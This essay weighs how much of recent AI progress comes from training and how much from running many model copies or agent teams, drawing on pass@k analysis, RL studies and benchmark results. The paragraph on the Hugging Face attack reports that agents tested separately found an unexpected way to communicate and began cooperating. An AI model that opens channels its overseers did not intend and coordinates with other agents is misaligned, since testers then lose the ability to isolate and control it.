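Pretraining may deserve more of the credit for gains at Google than at OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains by scaling up pretraining while OpenAI relied on its older base. They also say that Google probably spent less than 5% as much compute on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pretraining it. That figure doesn't show how much each stage contributed, because a small share of compute can still have a large effect. But the gains at these labs do show that post-training an old base was not the only way to stay competitive.

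OpenAI has since returned to pretraining. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that the company had fixed its earlier pretraining problems, and OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment (making a model behave as intended). Companies usually list all their investments when they launch a product, though, and we can't tell from this list what a new base model would have achieved without the RL.

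A more informative comparison comes from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives results for several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The sizes are in parameters, another word for weights:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
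| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The four Qwen models had the same teacher, but the smallest scored less than half as high as the largest in mathematics, so what post-training can achieve depends a good deal on the model it starts with. Training can also transfer much of a teacher's ability without any extra copies at the time of use. The 32B model in the table came within about ten points of its teacher on both tests. Epoch warns that distilled models may do better on familiar benchmarks than elsewhere, and that distillation is unlikely to replace large-scale RL, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

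Better data may matter more than size or clever algorithms. Researchers measure software progress by how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's post on the subject gives a rough guess that this compute falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a tenfold annual gain would make the later model's training about a million times as efficient. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

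The post suggests that most of the difference may come from data. Developers once trained models on largely unsorted web pages, but now they filter the text heavily and add synthetic examples of the skills they want. The computing savings can be large. In an early case of distillation, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of the computing budget. Spending on data also supports this view, as Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

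Epoch's author is not fully convinced, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Scale-dependent inventions such as the transformer may instead account for part of the measured gain. The estimates also leave out much of the progress in post-training, for which public data are poor. The argument makes it plausible that better training inputs contributed a great deal, but it doesn't give a percentage that we could compare with the contribution from running more copies. Copies run inside laboratories also produced some of the better data, since synthetic data comes from running models.

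### Learning to work in a team

Even where teams of agents clearly help, supporters of the training view can argue that models had to learn teamwork. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models lacked this skill, and the company now trains some of its models alongside other agents. Understanding AI reports that Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train" and mainly credited more general and powerful models for the eventual success.

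The same four steps of RL can train copies of a model to cooperate. In the holiday example from the start, a coordinator might send one copy to look up trains and another to look up hotels. If the combined itinerary scores well, the algorithm makes that division of work more likely next time. But a team's score is harder to learn from than an individual's, because an agent that found nothing useful gets the same reward as the one that found the cheap hotel. The algorithm may therefore reinforce the wrong behaviour. One remedy is to train only the coordinator and leave the workers' weights unchanged.

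OpenAI and Moonshot both train models to work in teams. OpenAI has described its approach only in outline. Moonshot's 2026 technical report on Kimi K2.5 gives more detail, and covers reinforcement learning with agents that work in parallel.

Pretraining and guidance from OpenAI also contribute to the models' skill at teamwork, alongside RL. In the InfoQ translation, Brown says that OpenAI gives its agents some guidance on sensible ways to communicate, and that the models have learned a lot about organising work from human writing.

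The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a model keeps this skill outside the settings where it learned it. According to 许, Brown said that OpenAI was testing the agents separately, but they found an unexpected way to communicate and began to cooperate. He suspects that the habit carried over from training, where every other agent they met had been a partner. If he is right, the cooperation came from the weights rather than from a scaffold, since nobody had set the agents up as a team.

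Ethan Mollick, who teaches management and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, changed his mind for similar reasons. He had expected people would have to design teams of agents much as they design companies, deciding who does what and who reports to whom. He now thinks models have largely learned to do this themselves. When he asked OpenAI's Codex to brainstorm ideas for an article, it started three agents without further instructions. When he sketched three teams in a few sentences, it created thirteen agents and worked out the rest.

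Mollick doesn't say whether thirteen agents produced better ideas than one. In Cursor's experiment with SQLite, the reorganised swarm did better with the same models, which is some evidence that design still matters.

### If copies help only after training

A supporter of the training view can argue that the gains from teams are gains from training. An untrained team achieves little, and teams became useful only when the models improved. Brown makes a related point about computation in general. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, he says that GPT-3 couldn't have done much even with a $10 million budget, whereas today's models can do far more with $10,000 than with $10.

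The premise is too strong if it means that copies were useless before laboratories trained models for teamwork. Kim and colleagues found a large gain from a coordinated team in 2025, before the release of GPT-5.6, which Brown regards as OpenAI's first model with a true multi-agent system. Even if the premise were right, it would show that training is necessary for the gain, not that training supplies most of it.

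A variation on the earlier invented benchmark makes the difference clear:

| | One copy | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 20 |
| New model | 30 | 75 |

Here a team of copies of the old model does no better than a single copy, so running more copies helps only after training. Moving from the old model to a team of the new one gains 55 points. A single copy of the new model gains only 10, so the other 45 depend on both the training and the team.

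Averaging the two orders gives the model 32.5 points and the copies 22.5. The model's larger share is less informative than it appears, because this method always gives the model at least half when a team of the old model gains nothing. If a is the gain from using the new model alone and b is the further gain from adding the team, the model gets a + b/2 and the copies get b/2, however small a is.

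Under the formula, Brown's estimate that the copies deserve less than 10% of the credit also requires b to be less than 20% of the total gain, which means that one copy of the new model would have achieved more than 80% of it. For a single problem, the gain can only be measured as a chance of success, so if the team was sure to find the proof, one copy would have needed more than an 80% chance of finding it. One copy might have had that chance if it had been given years to work. In the time the team took, however, it could have written only about a ten-thousandth as much as the team did, and OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that this would have been enough.

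## What many independent attempts can and cannot achieve

The simplest way to use 10,000 copies of a model is to give them all the same problem and never let them communicate. The outcome then depends on how often a single attempt succeeds and whether anyone can identify the successful attempts.

### Two models with the same score

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

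pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula still holds when copies of a model share the same gaps, because attempts at a given task differ only by chance. A shared gap makes p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, low for the tasks it affects.

Suppose two models each solve 2% of a benchmark's tasks on average. Model A has a 2% chance on every task. Model B has a 4% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half.

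| Attempts per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

Models A and B have the same score on the usual measure, one attempt per task, and nearly the same score with ten attempts. But 100 copies of A solve 87% of the tasks, while B cannot solve more than 50% with any number of copies.

No number of failures can prove that p is exactly zero. After 10,000 failures in a row, we can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.03%. Language models also usually give any text at least a tiny probability, so unlimited attempts would eventually solve any problem. We therefore use "zero" to mean that success is too rare to find with any affordable number of copies.

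Researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited sample. They generate N attempts, count the successes and calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success. If exactly one of ten attempts succeeds, half of the possible groups of five include that attempt, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting p = 0.1 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 41%, but this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

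### What 10,000 attempts achieved

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues made the best-known measurements. They gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each mathematics or programming problem, and up to 250 at each of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. They then counted the problems that at least one attempt solved.

| Benchmark | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
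|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | eight Pythia models | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

Many attempts by a weaker model solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best system of the time, which solved 43% in one attempt. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

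The Pythia models' failure on CodeContests resembles model B's results on the bad half of its tasks. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on too little code.

They also plotted success against the number of attempts, with attempts on a logarithmic scale. Models from the same family gave curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways, so a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of a better model's attempts to match it. If that multiple were 20, the weaker model would need 20 attempts to match one by the better model, and 2,000 to match 100. Training and copies would then be interchangeable at a fixed rate, as long as the weaker model had some chance of solving the problem. The rate depends on the task, though. For the same amount of computation, the smaller of two Llama 3 models solved more MATH problems, while the larger one nearly always did better on CodeContests.

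### Choosing among the attempts

A high pass@k is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. When Brown and colleagues increased Llama-3-8B's attempts at each MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when they had to choose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

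Voting selects the most common answer, so it fails when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives various other answers the rest of the time. A vote among 1,000 copies would be right less than once in a thousand, because that wrong answer would almost always get more votes. If no wrong answer came up more than 10% of the time, the same 30% would be enough for the vote to be right nearly every time. Voting therefore makes a model more consistent, which helps on questions where its most common answer is correct and hurts on the others.

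Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, tested voting with up to 40 copies. For programming tasks, where two answers are rarely identical, they picked the program most similar to all the others. These are their results for GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Model | GSM8K, one copy | GSM8K, 40 copies | MMLU, one copy | MMLU, 40 copies |
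|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 35% | 59% | 42% | 51% |
| Llama2-70B | 54% | 74% | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73% | 85% | 59% | 70% |

In an often-cited result, 40 copies of Llama2-13B beat one copy of Llama2-70B in arithmetic. The table covers both models with one copy and with 40, so the gains from adding copies and from using the bigger model can be compared. Going from one copy of Llama2-13B to 40 copies of Llama2-70B adds 39 points in arithmetic. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made, the extra copies account for 22 points and the bigger model for 17. On MMLU, the copies account for 7 points of an 18-point gain and the model for 11, so the main cause depends on the test, even with the same models and number of copies. On HumanEval, a programming test, the number of copies mattered less than the choice of model, since 40 copies of Llama2-70B solved 33%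 of the problems and one copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 67%.

Later results also show that the gains from voting level off early. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed an experiment covering 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, in which a vote of five raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 74.7%. But *EMS* (2026) found that going from 9 to 13 voters on GPQA, a hard science test, added only about 1.5% to accuracy and used 29.9% more tokens. Voting can even lower an agent's success rate. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), a web-browsing agent proposed several actions at each step and took the most common one. On one benchmark, its success rate fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with 20, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

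### Where good verifiers exist

A verifier avoids these problems because it can pick out a single correct attempt among thousands. Formal mathematics has the best verifiers, such as Lean, though people still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean. Programming has test suites, and in cybersecurity one can often run an attack to see if it works. Word problems, medical advice and creative writing usually have only a weak automatic check or none at all.

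Even programming tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results for the same code. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the benchmark lists as correct.

A verifier that accepts wrong answers is a bigger problem when correct answers are rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and the tests pass every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones. Then about ten wrong programs pass for each correct one, so a program that passes has a 9% chance of being correct. Running more copies produces more passing programs but doesn't improve that chance.

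Recent tests of leading models fit this picture. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests that gave agents much larger token budgets than usual. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI concludes that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work. It also found that newer models gain more from a bigger budget. However, its published curves plot success against total tokens and don't separate the effect of longer attempts from that of additional ones.

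### Does reinforcement learning only save attempts?

RL uses the same verifiers during training, so it may only teach the model to do in one attempt what used to take many. If RL raises the chance of solving a task from 2% to 40%, the base model could have reached 40% with about 25 attempts and a verifier. RL has then removed the need for 24 extra copies, but it hasn't made the task newly solvable. If the base model's chance was effectively zero, RL has added an ability that no realistic number of copies could provide.

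Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested which of these happens in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models with RL-trained versions of the same models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, giving each the same number of attempts. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32B base model was about nine points ahead of its RL-trained version after 128 attempts.

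An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model has a 2% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. RL raises that chance to 50% on 70% of the tasks but lowers it to zero on the other 30%, because training concentrates the model on the approaches that have worked most often.

| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 87% |
| RL-trained model | 35% | 70% |

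From about 60 attempts onwards, the base model is ahead.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve almost all the AIME 2024 problems that the RL-trained model solved. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RL had made correct solutions more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, the distilled model they tested solved more problems than its base model however many attempts they allowed.

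With each of the six RL algorithms tested, the trained model's success rate on a single attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's rate of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

### Lucky guesses and short training runs

Over many attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Luck may also explain the 57% that tiny Pythia-160M reached on MATH.

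*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of it. When only the answer had to be correct, the base model caught up, as before. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

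Their measure also has a weakness because it relies on an 8B model to judge the reasoning. They had far too many solutions to mark by hand, but they collected several verdicts on each one and did some manual checks. RL brought no improvement on Minerva, and its effect on two easier benchmarks was unclear.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the solutions themselves. Among the hardest problems the base model solved, it had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 in GSM8K and five of six in AIME. They also saw base models pull ahead in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Lucky guesses can therefore explain part of the base models' advantage in mathematics, but probably not all of it.

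Another reply is that the RL runs were too short or too narrow. According to Wen and colleagues, the 2025 paper ProRL found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged RL training but also reported some loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, an RL-trained model whose developers reported gains for up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead in programming.

Longer training also has limits. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that simply extending one run caused a sharp drop in programming scores. RL often penalises a model for moving too far from a saved earlier version of itself. Progress resumed after the developers replaced that saved version with a more recent one.

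### The dispute in 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for pass@k to better explain why the base models overtake the RL-trained ones. RL typically makes eight or so attempts at each training problem. If just one succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is probably around 1/8, and 256 attempts are then practically certain to include a success. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still makes the model's attempts more alike, which can leave other problems unsolved.

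Their experiment with a 7B model fits this account. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, first-attempt success on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Such training has no successes to reinforce, so it has to work by making failed approaches less likely, which leads the model to try others. Ordinary RL also made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number.

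A model can therefore gain new abilities even as its pass@k falls. Comparing totals hides this, so it is better to compare the models on each problem. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) gives the base and RL-trained models the same number of attempts, then counts the problems solved by both, by only the base model, by only the RL-trained model, and by neither.

Other results suggest that the answer depends on how and where developers apply RL:

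- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a partly pretrained model and improved both its first attempts and its best of 32 in school arithmetic. When fine-tuning on worked solutions came first, RL only made existing abilities more reliable.
- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in several model families by giving guidance from a teacher model on problems at the edge of the model's ability. The new abilities may have come from the teacher, as in distillation.
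- *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, with three RL algorithms and several models. Yue and colleagues had suggested that tasks of this kind, in which a model acts and sees the result over many turns, might be what RL needed.
- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the sceptics. It found that RL changed which outputs a model produced but not how the model internally represented errors in arithmetic.

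The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that RL mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds and may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence. That seems a fair reading, but the evidence comes mainly from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The leading laboratories' RL runs are probably much larger, and they don't publish base versions of their best models, so outsiders can't compare those models before and after RL.

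### What each answer means for the credit

If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, copies and post-training are substitutes, and the credit each receives depends heavily on which is counted first. In the invented example above, going from one attempt by the base model to 100 by the RL-trained model gains 68 points. Counting training first credits it with 33 points and the copies with 35. Counting the copies first credits them with about 85 points and training with −17, because 100 attempts by the base model would have scored higher than 100 by the RL-trained model. Averaging the two orders gives the copies 60 points and training 8.

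That calculation assumes a perfect verifier. Without one, users can't pick out the correct answers behind the base model's 87%, but they still get the trained model's 35%, which takes only a single attempt. RL uses the verifier during training, so users benefit without having one themselves. RL can therefore account for most of the improvement on questions that users can't check, even if it adds no new abilities.

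If RL does add abilities, the gains on tasks that only the trained model can solve come from RL, since any number of copies of the old model would have failed. Developers can also choose rewards that make gains from training harder to separate from gains from running more copies. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a model to maximise the best result from a group of attempts instead of the average, which keeps the attempts varied. Like training for teamwork, this helps only when someone runs several copies.

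For long tasks, the distinction between reliability and ability matters less. Suppose a job has 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A base model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about one job in 70,000. If RL raises the rate to 95% per step, the model finishes about one in 13, even though it has learned no new steps. To have an even chance of succeeding at least once, the trained model needs nine attempts and the base model needs about 49,000.

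## Whether teams of agents reach results that a single agent cannot

The 50-step job is much more likely to succeed if someone can check each step before the next one starts. Suppose five copies of the base model attempt every step, and the team continues from a version that passes. Each step then succeeds with a probability of 99.97%, and the whole job with a probability of about 98%. This takes as much work as five full attempts. Copies that never communicate would need about 49,000 attempts for an even chance of finishing the job.

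However, one agent with the same checks does even better. It repeats each step until it passes, so the whole job takes on average 1.25 times the work of a single attempt. The improvement comes from the checking, and the other four copies save only a little time. To show that teams can do what a single agent cannot, an experiment therefore has to give the single agent the same checks, the same budget and enough time to use them.

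### From one agent to a hundred

Anthropic tested teams of different sizes, all running Claude Opus 5.5, which was released on 22 September 2026. According to Understanding AI, the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to 10, and adding more agents beyond that helped much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

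The two-hour comparison also gave the teams unequal amounts of computation, 200 agent-hours for the 100 agents and 20 for the ten. Ten agents take 20 hours to use 200 agent-hours, so if they matched the larger team's two-hour result sooner than that, they did it with less computation.

Going from 10 agents to 100 therefore seems to have made the work faster and done little else. The step from one agent to 10 is harder to judge, because Understanding AI gives no scores for it and doesn't mention whether a single agent also caught up in the end. If it did, the extra agents only added speed. If its score levelled off below theirs, 10 agents reached a result that one could not, at least with the software Anthropic used.

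### Scores with and without a team

Earlier results from Anthropic cover several models, but only one team size for each. They come from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 scores in that model's system card, and R&D World (2026) collected the later scores.

| Model | One agent | Team | Share of the single agent's failures that the team removed |
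|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

Using a team improved results more when the model was stronger. This fits the idea that better models make better use of copies, although Anthropic may also have improved its scaffold or allowed its teams more tokens over those months.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 each have scores for a single agent and for a team, so the gain can be divided between the better model and the use of a team. Going from one Opus 4.8 agent to a team of Mythos 5 agents adds 9 points. Switching models first adds 3.7 points, and then moving to a team adds 5.3. Moving to a team first adds 4.2 points, and then switching models adds 4.8. The second change adds more in either order, and averaging the two orders attributes 4.25 points to the model and 4.75 to the team. A team of Opus 4.8 agents also scored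 0.5 points higher than one Mythos 5 agent.

The teams' 4.75-point lead over single agents is about the best public benchmark result for the view that gains come from running more copies, but the scores don't show how many tokens the teams used. If they used several times as many as the single agents, part of the lead came from extra computation, which one agent could also have used by working longer.

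More searching also means more chances to find an answer posted online. When Anthropic improved its method for catching such leaks, it flagged 11 more of the Opus 4.6 team's solutions and three more of the single agent's. It blocked the leaks and reran the team on those 11 questions, and the team still got eight right. It marked the single agent's three answers wrong without a rerun. Both scores fell by 0.24 points, so leaks explain very little of the gap.

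In OpenAI's figures, whether the new model or the team of agents added more depends on the baseline. Arcade, a software company, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 91.9% in Ultra mode, which uses a team. Arcade lists GPT-5.5 at 88%, so the new model added 0.8 points and the team added another 3.1. But R&D World lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software. Measured from that score, the new model added 5.4 points, more than the team's 3.1.

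### Studies with equal budgets

A single agent has a built-in advantage when the budget is fixed, because it keeps everything it has read and worked out in one continuous text. Team members have to tell each other what they have found, and a summary can't contain more information about the problem than the text it summarises. The team also uses tokens to write and read messages.

Researchers at Stanford tested this argument in 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two benchmarks of multi-step reasoning. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team, including chains in which each agent passes its work to the next, debates, and ensembles that combine several answers. With the same computing budget, the single agent almost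 always beat or matched the best team. The teams that debated did better than the other teams.

Structured teams beat the single agent only when the input was deliberately and heavily distorted, because dividing the work helped them separate the relevant text from the noise. Teams also helped weaker models more than stronger ones. A review of individual errors showed that a single agent sometimes reasoned too narrowly and missed an answer that a team found, but this happened too rarely to change the overall result.

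In the equal-budget tests by Kim and colleagues, the outcome depended heavily on the task. A coordinated team did much better than a single agent at financial analysis, while independent agents did much worse at sequential planning. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read the accounts while another looks at competitors. In sequential planning, each step depends on the one before, so agents that don't communicate each have only part of the plan.

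The best support for the claim that teams of agents can reach results a single agent cannot comes from a paper that scientists from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley released on 17 September 2026. Understanding AI reports that they compared several kinds of collaborating team with single agents. The teams scored higher on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. Understanding AI considers the question open because it is unclear whether the result holds beyond a few examples.

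Testing agents with "plenty" of resources is different from testing them on an equal budget. If a single agent stops improving long before it runs out of tokens, a team can beat it even if the team uses tokens inefficiently. The Stanford researchers asked which arrangement makes better use of a given number of tokens, while the Microsoft and Berkeley scientists were closer to asking which one gets better results in the end. A single agent could win the first comparison and lose the second, even with the same model and task.

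### Why the results differ

Task length probably explains much of the disagreement. As a hypothetical example, suppose a team has to pass its findings on four times, and the facts that matter have a 95% chance of surviving each handoff. They then have an 81% chance of surviving all four. A single agent might keep track of the same facts 98% of the time on a short problem, but only 60% of the time on a job that fills its context with a week of notes. The team would therefore be the better choice only for the longer job.

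Language models are known to perform worse as their input gets longer, a problem researchers call context rot. They become less able to pick out relevant information and tend to overlook what is in the middle of the text. The Stanford team's corrupted inputs imitate this effect on short problems. Cursor's explanation for the success of its coding swarm, that every agent had a small context, is also consistent with context rot.

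Teams also have an advantage on long tasks if the agents can check their progress along the way. Understanding AI reports that the Microsoft and Berkeley teams helped most on tasks with both features. Checks keep one agent's mistake from spreading to the others, and agents can use them to choose between competing versions instead of arguing. In a report on programming with teams of Claude agents, an engineer at Anthropic describes a system with no coordinator. Each agent picked what seemed the next most obvious problem and claimed it so the others wouldn't work on it. The engineer spent most of the effort on the environment, because running agents in a loop is "only useful if Claude can tell how to make progress".

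The multi-step questions in the Stanford study were text problems short enough for one agent to handle, and the agents had no tools to test partial answers. The study is good evidence about such questions but weak evidence about jobs that take days.

The models differ too. All four in the Stanford study date from 2025, when, according to Brown, messages from other agents still distracted OpenAI's reasoning models. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents made results worse once a single agent got more than 45% of a task right. On BrowseComp, single Claude agents scored between 84% and 88%, and teams still scored higher. Training for teamwork could explain why that threshold no longer seems to hold, as could a bigger budget for the teams. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams equal budgets, but the BrowseComp comparison may not have. Testing one agent against a team on the same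 budget, using a model trained to cooperate, would distinguish the two explanations.

### One copy can play every part

In theory, a computer with room for only one copy of a model could run a whole team of copies by taking turns, because the agents all have the same weights. This limits what any of these experiments could show. The computer would load the first agent's text, let the model write for a while, save the result, load the second agent's text and so on. Every agent would see the same messages as if they were all running at once, and the team would be just as likely to succeed. With 100 agents, the job would use the same number of tokens and take about 100 times as long.

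Under the strict definition of reach, which allows unlimited time, a team of copies has no more reach than one copy that takes every role in turn. The team can still have more reach than a single agent that works in one long context and loses track of what is in it. If the Microsoft and Berkeley result holds up, the team probably succeeded because it had separate contexts and divided the work, while running the agents at the same time only made it faster. In Goemans and colleagues' terms, the extra reach would be a systems gain from better organisation.

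This matters for the view that gains come from running more copies, because organising agents takes little hardware. A laboratory with few chips could also get results beyond a single agent's reach if it wrote the software, but it would take longer.

The argument fails when there isn't time for agents to take turns, such as when they have to defend 50 computers against an attack or each answer a customer within a minute. It also assumes that the scaffold switches between contexts. Most single agents in published comparisons don't work this way, although many now keep notes and start a clean context when the old one fills up, which achieves part of the same effect.

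### How much speed the copies buy

Economists call λ, the exponent in the rule that N workers finish a job N^λ times as fast as one, the "stepping on toes" parameter. To estimate it for AI agents, one can measure how long one agent takes to reach a certain score and how long N agents take to reach the same score:

λ = log(t₁ / t_N) / log N

Brown's rule of thumb is that four agents finish in half the time one agent takes. That gives λ = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, the bottom of Ord's range of 0.5 to 0.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Understanding AI, Ord says this range is "very much in line" with what economists have found for human teams.

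If N agents work N^λ times as fast as one, they use N^(1−λ) times as much computation in total. This is what Ord's range implies:

| Agents | Speed-up, λ = 0.5 | Total computation, λ = 0.5 | Speed-up, λ = 0.7 | Total computation, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times | 2 times | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32 | 126 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 631 | 16 |

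Ten thousand agents would thus be about 100 to 630 times as fast as one. They would use 100 times as much computation at the low end of that range and 16 times as much at the high end. If Ord's range applied to the Navier–Stokes run, one agent would have needed $65,000 to $410,000 worth of tokens instead of about $6.5 million, so well over 90% of the money went toward getting the answer sooner.

Patel told Brown that he was surprised not to see a bigger penalty for working in parallel. Brown replied that there isn't yet very good science on teams of this size. On these figures, the penalty could be very large. With λ at 0.5, 99% of the tokens would be used only to finish sooner, and the short running time would make that easy to miss.

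OpenAI's published curves stop at about 16 agents, and λ may not stay constant up to 10,000 agents. A constant λ implies that enough agents could finish any job arbitrarily fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a post about research in general, argues that we also need to know how quickly technology improves our ability to use growing amounts of effort in parallel.

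A simple alternative has a ceiling. Suppose a fraction s of the work has to happen in order, because each part needs the one before, and the rest divides perfectly. The speed-up is then

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

and can never exceed 1/s. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If 1% of the work is sequential, 1,000 agents are 91 times as fast as one and 10,000 agents are 99 times as fast. The two rules give similar answers for 10,000 agents when λ is 0.5, but they disagree about smaller teams. With a constant λ in Ord's range, 1,000 agents would have needed about 12 to 18 days for the Navier–Stokes proof. With 1% sequential work they would have needed about four days, barely longer than the 88 hours that 10,000 agents took. Brown's remark that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well fits the ceiling better than a constant λ.

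λ could also rise. Laboratories have only recently begun to train models for teamwork, and Understanding AI expects them to get better at it. The argument about taking turns sets an upper limit, however. If a team of N agents finishes in some time t, one copy that plays all the parts finishes in about N × t, so λ can't be more than 1 when the single copy is as well organised as the team. And if the single agent in an experiment never finishes, as in the Microsoft and Berkeley task, there is no t₁ to put into the formula. λ measures speed only, and it can't be calculated where reach differs.

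### Naam's ladder of diminishing returns

The futurist Ramez Naam looks at what more agents do to the difficulty of the problems a system can solve, which he calls intelligence. In an essay on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, he arranges the possible relationships between input and output on a ladder:

| Rung | What more input does |
|---|---|
| Super-linear | Twice the input gives more than twice the output. |
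| Linear | Twice the input gives twice the output, as when agents do separate jobs. |
| Power law | Output grows as input raised to a power below 1. Doubling the output takes 4 times the input at a power of 0.5, 32 times at 0.2 and 1,024 times at 0.1. |
| Logarithmic | Each multiplication of the input adds the same amount, so another five points might take another tenfold increase. |
| Sub-logarithmic | Each further tenfold increase adds less than the last, and the gains may stop at a ceiling. |

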